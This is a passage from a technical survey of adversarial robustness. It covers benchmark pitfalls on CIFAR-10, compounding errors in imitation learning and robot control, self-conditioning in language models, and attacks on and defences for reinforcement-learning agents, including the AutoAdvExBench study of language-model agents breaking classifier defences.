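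The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks on CIFAR-10 has narrowed as robustness has risen. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.68% clean accuracy, about one percentage point below the standard network on RobustBench, although the best standard networks reach 99.5%. Robustness and accuracy would be unlikely to improve together if they were inherently opposed on this dataset, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that much of the trade-off comes from training methods and limited data.

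Croce and colleagues found that robust training has other side effects. Most networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness were underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a standard network. Rescaling the scores removed much of the difference but not all. These networks were also worse at recognising images that belonged to none of their classes. Their robustness varied a lot between classes and was especially poor for deer.

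### When the standard test is wrong

Because the test is fixed, designers of new defences can aim for a high score on it. MeanSparse, published in 2024, adds a step to a network after training. Wherever an internal value is close to its average, the step replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. With this step added, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently a new record.

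But the added step also masks the gradient, as rounding does. An attack that ignored this step when calculating gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done with rounding, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. RobustBench lists the same reversal for MeanSparse on two other networks.

| Network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
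|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, an earlier network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and others | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases the improvement was a measurement error. AutoAttack's automatic warning did not detect the error, and the higher figure is still in use. Bunzel, for example, ranks MeanSparse first with 75.28%. The error was larger for a 2021 defence that added a differential equation to a network. That defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the organisers also tried perturbations made for the underlying network.

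For plain adversarial training, however, attacks other than AutoAttack have hardly changed the scores. MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered Wang and others' CIFAR-100 result from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for comparing networks that differ in training data or size, but it is much less reliable for judging a new component, particularly when the claimed gain is only a point or two.

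### Language models that break defences

Adapting an attack to each defence takes an expert's time, and language models might do this work more cheaply. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can.

The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of defences from published papers, and 24 known defences that had been rewritten to be easy to read for a self-study course. The 51 came from a search of more than 600,000 papers, which was narrowed to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code would not run after a few hours of effort. An agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files) receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images within the budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy on them falls below half the clean accuracy.

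General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages: it gets the classifier to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for the real code in March 2025, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the course exercises. With the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, so doing better on the exercises did not mean doing better on real code.

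The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%.

A successful attack in this benchmark is weaker evidence against a defence than one in a dedicated study, because the implementations may not use each defence's best settings. The low scores also reflect software problems as much as the difficulty of the attacks. In March 2025, 20 of the 51 attempts ended before the classifier ran properly, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Coding ability has improved quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that agents' success on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 4% to 55% in under a year. The published AutoAdvExBench scores stop with models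 from 2025 and are probably well below what the best models of late 2026 could achieve.

If agents become good at adapting attacks to individual defenses, a leaderboard could use them to test every new entry, which would address the main weakness of AutoAttack.

### Are small perturbations a realistic threat?

All of these scores assume an attacker who must keep every pixel close to its original value. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and others looked for real situations in which an attacker would face this limit and found few convincing ones. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone uploading a forbidden image can crop it, add a border or choose another image. Gilmer and his coauthors wanted researchers to start with what a particular attacker can do and wants to achieve.

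Defenders of the small-norm test mostly accept that it is unrealistic. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use. The test is at least precise. It is also one of the easiest versions of the problem, and the best network still fails it on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 paper by Javier Rando and others, calls small perturbations a toy problem and says progress on it has been slow over a decade of work. But it also argues that newer problems, such as stopping people from talking a language model into harmful answers, are worse for research because success is much harder to define and defences are much harder to compare.

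The critics' strongest evidence is that robustness to one kind of perturbation often doesn't carry over to others. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. A high score under a small-norm attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of perturbation.

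### Benchmarks without an attacker

For many uses, ordinary disturbances such as fog or a shaking camera matter more than an attacker. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created two benchmarks for such disturbances in 2019. One of them, ImageNet-C, contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. A network's score is the average over all of them. The test doesn't search for the worst case of each kind of damage, so a network can score well while failing badly on a few images. The changes are also much larger than 4/255 and easy to see.

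RobustBench also ranks networks on this kind of damage. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, especially those trained with an ℓ2 budget, were usually much more accurate on damaged images than standard ones. But training for random noise gave no protection against attacks in Robey and colleagues' experiments.

ImageNet-P measures stability instead of accuracy. Each test is a short sequence of frames in which a photograph changes gradually, for example by tilting or getting brighter. The flip rate is the share of neighbouring pairs of frames that get different labels. If a network labels 31 frames "cat" except for one in the middle, which it labels "dog", two of the 30 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 2/30, or 6.7%. For sequences of random noise, each frame is compared with the first one instead, because neighbouring frames are no more closely related than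 other frames. A network that labels every frame "dog" has a flip rate of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

ImageNet-P's sequences look like video from a moving camera, so it is the closest of these tests to what a robot or a car would see. But the frames are fixed in advance, so a network's mistake on one frame doesn't change the next.

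## 2010 to 2026: how errors spread when a system's outputs shape its next inputs

A robustness score is measured on a fixed batch of inputs, but in a car or a robot, a mistake on one frame changes the frames that follow. Whether the score still applies there depends on how much it guarantees and on how the system behaves after an error.

### When a fixed-batch result carries over

Suppose an agent plays a game by using pictures of the screen to choose among a few moves, and an attacker may perturb every picture within a budget. The agent first plays once without perturbations, passing through states s₁, s₂, …, s_T. A verifier then proves, for each of these states, that no allowed perturbation of the picture changes the agent's move.

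The attacked agent also starts in s₁. The perturbation cannot change its first move, so the game goes to s₂ as before. The same argument applies at s₂ and every later state, so the attacked run is identical to the recorded one, whatever perturbations the attacker picks. In this case, T separate proofs about T fixed pictures guarantee the whole rollout.

The argument depends on four conditions. The attacker can change what the agent sees but not the game itself. The game must be deterministic, or the proofs must cover every state that chance could lead to. The agent must choose each move from the current picture alone, because a memory of earlier perturbed pictures could affect a later move. The moves must also be discrete, because a perturbation will usually shift a continuous action, such as a steering angle, by a small amount and so change the next state.

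A high average is much weaker than a proof at every state. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

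H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step is 99% accurate, the chance of a run without errors falls to one half after 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases this to 693 steps, about ten times as many.

The steps of a real rollout are rarely independent, though, because neighbouring frames look alike and a network that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the next. An average error rate of 1% over runs of 100 steps means one error per run on average. Every run could contain one error, or one run in a hundred could have an error at every step while the rest have none. The share of runs with an error could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100% with the same average.

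### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

An average from a fixed batch also describes only the states in that batch, and a mistake can take the system to states outside it. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much damage this can do when a policy learns by copying an expert, such as a human driver. The policy's errors come from imperfect training, not from an adversary who chooses when they happen.

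Let ε be the share of steps on which the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Over a run of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε.

To see why, consider the first mistake. Until then the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, ε gives no information about the policy's behaviour, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain, including step t. The extra cost is at most

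Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T · Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy averages 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states, but its extra cost could be as high as 10. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound.

Some tasks are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. In the simplest such task, the program has to repeat the previous bit. After a mistake, it repeats its own wrong bit until a second mistake happens to correct it. If the error rate is 0.001 whenever the previous bit is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong bits in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200. A fixed-batch test, which supplies the correct previous bit each time, would give estimates of 0.1 and 0.2.

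### Training on the states that the policy reaches

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε on the states it visits itself. If a single wrong action, followed by perfect play from the expert, adds at most u to the total cost, then the policy's extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. The proof compares a run in which the policy hands over to the expert after t − 1 steps with one in which it hands over after t steps. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t, so the expected cost rises by at most u times the chance that the policy's action is wrong. Adding up these increases over all T steps gives the bound.

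If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

The bound requires a policy that does well on its own states, and these depend on the policy. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed for this, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

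1. Record the expert at work and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After the last round, DAgger keeps the policy that performs best in validation. Like DAgger, adversarial training uses the current model to get new training inputs in each round, but it searches for the most harmful inputs instead of taking the ones the policy encounters.

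After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well on the states it reaches as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected. This guarantee assumes a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks don't have. It is also weak if no policy of the chosen type can handle all those states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A simple linear controller used tiny images of the game to steer five times a second. When it learned only from a human's laps, more laps did not help, because they were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each.

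In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck, and covered about 3,000 of a stage's roughly 4,250 units.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a classifier identified words one letter at a time and also received its previous prediction as input. It reached 83.6% accuracy when trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Only 26 of its 154 input values depended on its previous prediction, so its mistakes could not move its inputs very far from the training data.

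### Systems that shrink deviations

How far a small error spreads depends largely on whether the system shrinks or magnifies deviations from its path. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing deviation d by a fixed factor a and adds a new error of 0.01:

dₜ₊₁ = a · dₜ + 0.01.

If a is 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, since 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. After 50 steps, it reaches 0.5 if a is 1 and about 11.6 if a is 1.1. The error added at each step is the same size in all three cases, so a test that measures errors one step at a time would give all three systems the same score.

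A system that shrinks deviations is contracting, or stable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong form of the definition. Take any two runs with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

|xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁| ≤ C ρᵗ |x₁ − x′₁| + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ |uₖ − u′ₖ|.

The effect of any difference in the starting state or in an action fades by a factor of ρ per step, although C allows for some growth at first. If both runs start in the same state and no action is off by more than e, they always stay within Ce/(1 − ρ) of each other. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, as in the example.

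This gives a second way for a fixed-batch result to carry over, which works for steering angles. If no allowed perturbation moves the action by more than e, and the car and its policy together are stable, the attacked car stays within Ce/(1 − ρ) of its normal path. The limit on the action has to hold at every state within that distance of the path, not just on it, so a test on recorded frames alone isn't enough.

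Some systems, like a marble in a bowl, are stable without correction, but others, like a broom balanced on a hand, are stable only while a good policy keeps correcting them.

### Exponential growth in imitation learning

The quadratic bound counts an action as correct only if it equals the expert's exactly. That is reasonable for discrete actions such as button presses, but a learned steering angle practically never matches the expert's exactly, so the error rate ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues studied what happens when actions are continuous and the learner's are close to the expert's but not identical.

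If the learned policy and the system are stable together, the extra cost is at most a constant times the total error on the expert's states over the run. But a policy learned from a stable expert can be unstable even if it copies the expert closely.

Their central example has two systems, each with its own expert. A learner that copies the expert on the demonstrated states has only one thing left to choose, the number a by which it multiplies any sideways deviation to get its correction. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + a in the first system and by a − 0.95 in the second. The first expert uses a = −1.2 and the second uses a = 0.95, so each removes a deviation in one step. But the demonstrations contain no sideways deviations and look identical in both systems.

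The two multipliers always differ by 2.15, so whatever value of a the learner picks, at least one of them has an absolute value of at least 1.075. A multiplier of 1.075 makes a deviation grow about 37-fold in 50 steps. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves, but then the learner would not be copying the expert.

Small learning errors elsewhere in the full construction cause the first push sideways. Under the resulting theorem, the extra cost over H steps is, for some problems, at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy that acts on the current state, with either no randomness or randomness that is the same in every state. If the system isn't stable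 by itself, the factor becomes 2ᴴ for some problems, and no kind of policy avoids it.

These are worst cases that Simchowitz and colleagues built for the proof, so they don't show that ordinary robots behave this way. The problem disappears if the learner knows how the system responds to actions, or if the expert's runs are varied enough to cover the area around the path.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the constructed stable system. As training went on, the plain imitator's error on held-out demonstrations fell while it performed worse in rollouts, so choosing a checkpoint by held-out error would have meant picking a worse policy. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies.

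### Acting without looking, and noisy demonstrations

Roboticists had already found ways to make imitation learning work better in practice. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two of these methods prevent errors from growing exponentially, each under different conditions.

In action chunking, the policy plans several actions from one observation and carries them all out before observing again. If the system is stable by itself, deviations shrink between observations. Suppose a bad reaction makes a deviation at most five times as large, and each step without a new reaction then multiplies it by 0.9. After 16 such steps, the deviation is at most 5 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.93, times its original size, so it shrinks from one chunk to the next. Zhang and colleagues proved that with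 long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The policy has to carry out the whole chunk, because planning 16 actions but observing again after the first gives no such protection.

In tests, a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool succeeded far more often when it carried out slightly longer chunks of actions. The arm's low-level controllers tracked the commanded positions, so the system the policy controlled was stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, lacks this stability, and chunking severely hurt performance there.

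For systems of the second kind, one can add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The training data then includes the expert's corrections of small deviations. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the system and the policies are smooth and the expert is stable, the error in use grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that half of the demonstrations have no added noise. On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as DAgger, although all the data was collected before training any policy.

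Random noise gave image classifiers almost no protection against attacks. It works better here because the system magnifies the noise most in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the demonstrations cover those directions best.

### Measurements on robot tasks

The guarantee for chunking assumes that a robot shrinks deviations at the same rate everywhere. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) checked this assumption on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting an object, making coffee and opening a cabinet.

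At each state tested, Goyal added random noise to the movement in the robot's next action. The noise was about as large as a trained policy's usual error. For two tasks without their own policy, Goyal used the noise size from another task. The run then continued either open-loop, with the robot carrying out the rest of its planned or recorded actions without new observations, or closed-loop, where the policy took a new observation and planned again at every step. Goyal compared each closed-loop run with an undisturbed one that used the same random draws, so any difference between them could come only from the injected error.

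For each state, Goyal fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the runs:

log(distance after j steps) ≈ α + λj.

A positive λ means that the deviation grows. Goyal labelled a state "unstable" if λ was clearly positive, "stable" if it was clearly negative, and "deadband" if it was too close to zero or too uncertain to call either way. For four of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of states from the demonstrations that received each open-loop label. The last column gives the results when the fit uses only the first eight steps.

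| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Deadband, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 69.7 |
| Hang a tool | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 65.6 |
| Make coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 42.0 |
| Open a cabinet | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 | 74.4 |

The other tasks gave similar results. Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of states were stable in any open-loop test, and between 3% and 31% were unstable. Over eight steps, between 40% and 85% were unstable, while the stable share was almost the same.

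The unstable shares depend so much on the window because the runs separated quickly in the first few steps and then stayed roughly the same distance apart. Part of the early separation may reflect the time the arm needs to carry out the altered command. The shares also depend on the cut-off, which Goyal describes as a doubling or halving over the window, or a rate of 0.029 for 24 steps. But on the lifting task a quarter of the rates were above 0.035 and only 22% of the states passed, which suggests that the cut-off was higher. The published figures fit a cut-off of 0.043 for both windows. At that rate a deviation grows 2.8-fold in 24 steps but only 1.4-fold in eight, so the eight-step column counts some fairly modest growth as unstable.

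Most deviations in these results stayed about the same size. There was no sustained exponential growth like that in the worst-case theorems, and little sign of the steady shrinking that the guarantee for chunking relies on. Deviations that stay the same size can still be harmful if new errors keep arriving, as in the example with a = 1. Goyal injected only one error per run, so the measurements don't show how errors from many steps add up.

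Replanning from a new observation at every step helped less than one might expect. Closed-loop measurements were available for the ten tasks that had a trained policy, and only 3 to 88 states per task were stable. Where a deviation grew in the open-loop regime, replanning often stopped the growth but almost never reversed it. Goyal explains that clean demonstrations seldom show how to recover, which is also why DAgger and noisy demonstrations help. The injected noise was random, and an attacker who could choose its direction and timing might do more damage.

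Goyal also trained a network to predict the open-loop label from camera images and the robot's joint readings. Given one unstable and one stable state, the network identified the unstable one 63% to 94% of the time on the demonstration and rollout data that had enough stable examples to test. A robot might therefore be able to recognise some of the moments when an error would spread.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

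A language model's output also becomes part of its next input, since it reads the conversation so far before each reply. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes earlier in the conversation lead to more mistakes, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn count as wrong.

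Without working through the problem in writing, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, which the formula for independent steps does not account for.

The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the record, so length alone has some effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record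 full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Larger models made fewer mistakes initially, but they were no better at ignoring mistakes already in the record. Earlier errors did not affect models trained to reason in writing before answering. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed to complete four.

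## 2017 to 2026: attacks and guarantees for agents that act step by step

The errors in the last section came from imperfect training or random noise. An attacker who perturbs what an agent sees can choose errors that do lasting harm and cause them when they matter most. Most research on such attackers concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, such as points in a game.

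### Perturbed frames in Atari games

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with three different methods to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent saw the last four frames of its game, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to perturb the agent's input at every step.

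With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the agents often lost half their score or more. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the perturbed frame as such a file would erase the attack. The attacker therefore needs direct access to the network's input, which is a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes but allows large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, this attack added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations made for one agent also lowered the scores of others trained on the same game, though less than perturbations made for those agents.

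As with classifiers, random noise was a weak attack. In tests on Pong, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found gradient perturbations orders of magnitude more effective. It also showed that an attack can be more effective with fewer perturbed frames if the attacker uses the agent's estimate of its future reward to choose when to perturb.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied timing in five games: Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert. When the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing, and the agent has little preference between moving up and down. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the agent strongly prefers one move. Their attack computes

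c(s) = (probability of the most preferred action) − (probability of the least preferred action)

and perturbs the frame only when c(s) exceeds a threshold. It then uses a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, to make the agent choose its least preferred action. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. A confident agent thus shows the attacker which moments matter.

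Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to a chosen state. Their attacker used a model that predicts future frames to plan a sequence of actions leading to that state. The attacker then perturbed the current frame so that the agent would take the first action, and planned again from the new state. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted poorly. The targets were states that a random sequence of actions had reached, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could reach a state chosen to cause harm.

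### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave these attacks a general form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a probability p(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each move, and a discount γ below 1. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now.

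The new element is a set B(s) of false observations the attacker may show the agent in state s. The agent sees some ŝ from this set and takes action a with probability π(a|ŝ), but the next state depends on a and the true state s. For example, a car with a falsified GPS reading steers as if it were somewhere other than its true location.

For a fixed policy π, the expected total reward V under the strongest attacker satisfies

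V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

This is the standard equation for an agent's best policy, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Since the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The strongest attacker therefore solves a sequential decision problem, in which the term γV(s′) accounts for the later effects of each mistake.

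An attack that considers one step at a time ignores how the agent's action affects later rewards. Maximal action difference, one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, picks the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per step for up to 100 steps. One false observation always makes it take a slower route, which earns 0.8 points per step. Another gives it a 10% chance per step of driving into a ditch, which ends the run. The attack would pick the first because it changes the robot's action every time, but the robot would still earn 80 points. The second changes the action only a tenth of the time, yet it reduces the robot's average total to about nine points.

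Some of these weaknesses would remain even with a better neural network. Zhang and colleagues describe a world of three states in which one of two actions earns a point in each state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best policy in the absence of an attack has an expected total reward of 100. If the attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other, that policy always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has an expected total reward of 50 with or without the attack, because it ignores what it sees. Zhang and colleagues also proved that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state.

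Memory can help an agent resist attacks on its observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an attacker shift an agent's apparent position by one square in a small grid world. The attacker could make an agent that otherwise reached its goal walk repeatedly into a trap. A policy that used past observations almost completely avoided the problem.

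### How much reward an attack can cost

A natural hope is that an agent whose actions barely change under attack will lose little reward. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper has a theorem to this effect. Let D be the largest change that any allowed false observation can make to the agent's action probabilities in any state, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). Let R be the largest absolute reward for a single step. The theorem limits the lost value to

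2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R · D.

The constant is slightly too small. Zhang and colleagues took their proof from a result in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which has two terms, and their version omits a division of the first by 1 − γ. Restoring it gives

2RD / (1 − γ)².

A direct argument gives the same limit. At each step, the attack changes the agent's choice with probability at most D. A changed choice can at most replace the best possible future, worth R/(1 − γ), with the worst, worth −R/(1 − γ). Summing this loss over all steps, with the discount, gives the formula.

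A simple game shows that the correction is necessary. The agent earns R per step until a wrong action sends it permanently to a state where it loses R per step. It never takes that action without the attack, which gives it a 1% chance of doing so at each step. With γ = 0.5, the attack reduces the agent's value from 2R to about 1.921R. This loss of 0.079R exceeds the published limit of 0.060R but is within the corrected limit of 0.080R.

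At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the two constants are close, at 19,802 and 20,000. Total reward lies between −100R and 100R, so an attack can reduce it by at most 200R, and the corrected limit is below 200R only if D is below 1%. In general, the theorem is informative only if D is below 1 − γ. If rewards are never negative, an agent can lose at most 100R, and the threshold is halved, to 0.5% at γ = 0.99.

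This condition is hard to meet. Many robot policies draw each action from a Gaussian distribution. When the action is a single number, D stays below 1% only if no perturbation shifts the mean by more than about a fortieth of the standard deviation. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem helps only if no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action in any state.

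Loose mathematics alone does not explain the threshold either. In the game above with γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of the wrong action lowers the agent's value from 100R to about −0.5R, a drop of about half the largest possible loss. Small changes in behaviour are safe only when the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the theorem does not assume that it can.

### Training policies that change less

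Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to guide training, adding a penalty for the largest change in the agent's actions that a perturbation could cause in each state visited. Finding that change is a search like the ones attackers run. An ordinary gradient search gets stuck at the start because the change and its slope are both zero there. They either added random noise to the search or calculated an upper limit on the change with linear bounds like those that verifiers use.

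The table shows average scores in three Atari games. The agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. The attack is ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, applied to every frame. The last column gives the share of actions in the test runs that are guaranteed by the bounds to stay the same under any perturbation within the budget.

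| Game | DQN | DQN, attacked | With penalty | With penalty, attacked | Proven actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In Pong and Freeway, the proofs cover every step, which guarantees the scores of those test runs but not of games that start differently.

The guarantee weakens quickly once some steps lack a proof. If an attacker could choose between two actions at each of 50 steps, a complete check would have to follow up to 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁵. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, the agent kept its full score of about 44,700 under PGD, but only 47.5% of its actions had proofs. PGD attacks each frame separately, so this score is weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attacker who plans ahead.

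Simply training on perturbed inputs works fairly well for image classifiers, but it failed for these agents. A DQN trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10.1 in Pong without an attack and −21 with one. One likely reason is that an agent under attack plays badly during training, so it learns from poor experience.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots, whose actions are continuous. An ordinary agent controlling Humanoid, a two-legged figure, scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. The best version trained with the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under attack. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the penalty raised the score under attack only from 733 to 1,403, compared with about 3,500 without an attack.

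### Attackers that learn

None of those five attacks solved the attacker's full decision problem. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a second agent to solve it. This agent observes the true state, chooses a perturbation and receives the negative of the victim's reward. It learns only from the victim's behaviour, so it doesn't need the victim's gradients.

An attacker that has to choose a whole image at every step is hard to train. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) therefore split the task in two. A trained "director" decides which way to push the victim's choice of action, and an ordinary gradient attack finds the perturbation that pushes it furthest that way. The director has far less to learn because an Atari agent has at most 18 actions. They proved that a perfect director would produce the strongest possible attack.

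In Pong, with a perturbation budget of only 0.0002, maximising the change in the DQN's action probabilities left it with a score of 15 out of 21. Minimising the probability of its preferred action reduced the score to −10, and the director reduced it to −21, meaning the agent lost every point. The 2021 attacker, which has to learn whole images, left the score at 20 after the same number of training steps. So an attack that is optimal in theory can be very weak in practice, and a good score against it is weak evidence of robustness.

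The next table gives average scores for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that receives 111 numbers as its observation at each step. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.15 on normalised observations. Negative scores mostly mean that the robot walked backwards.

| Training | No attack | Largest action change | Learned attacker | With director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Penalty on action changes | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
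| Penalty, memory and learned attacker | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Training against the director | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

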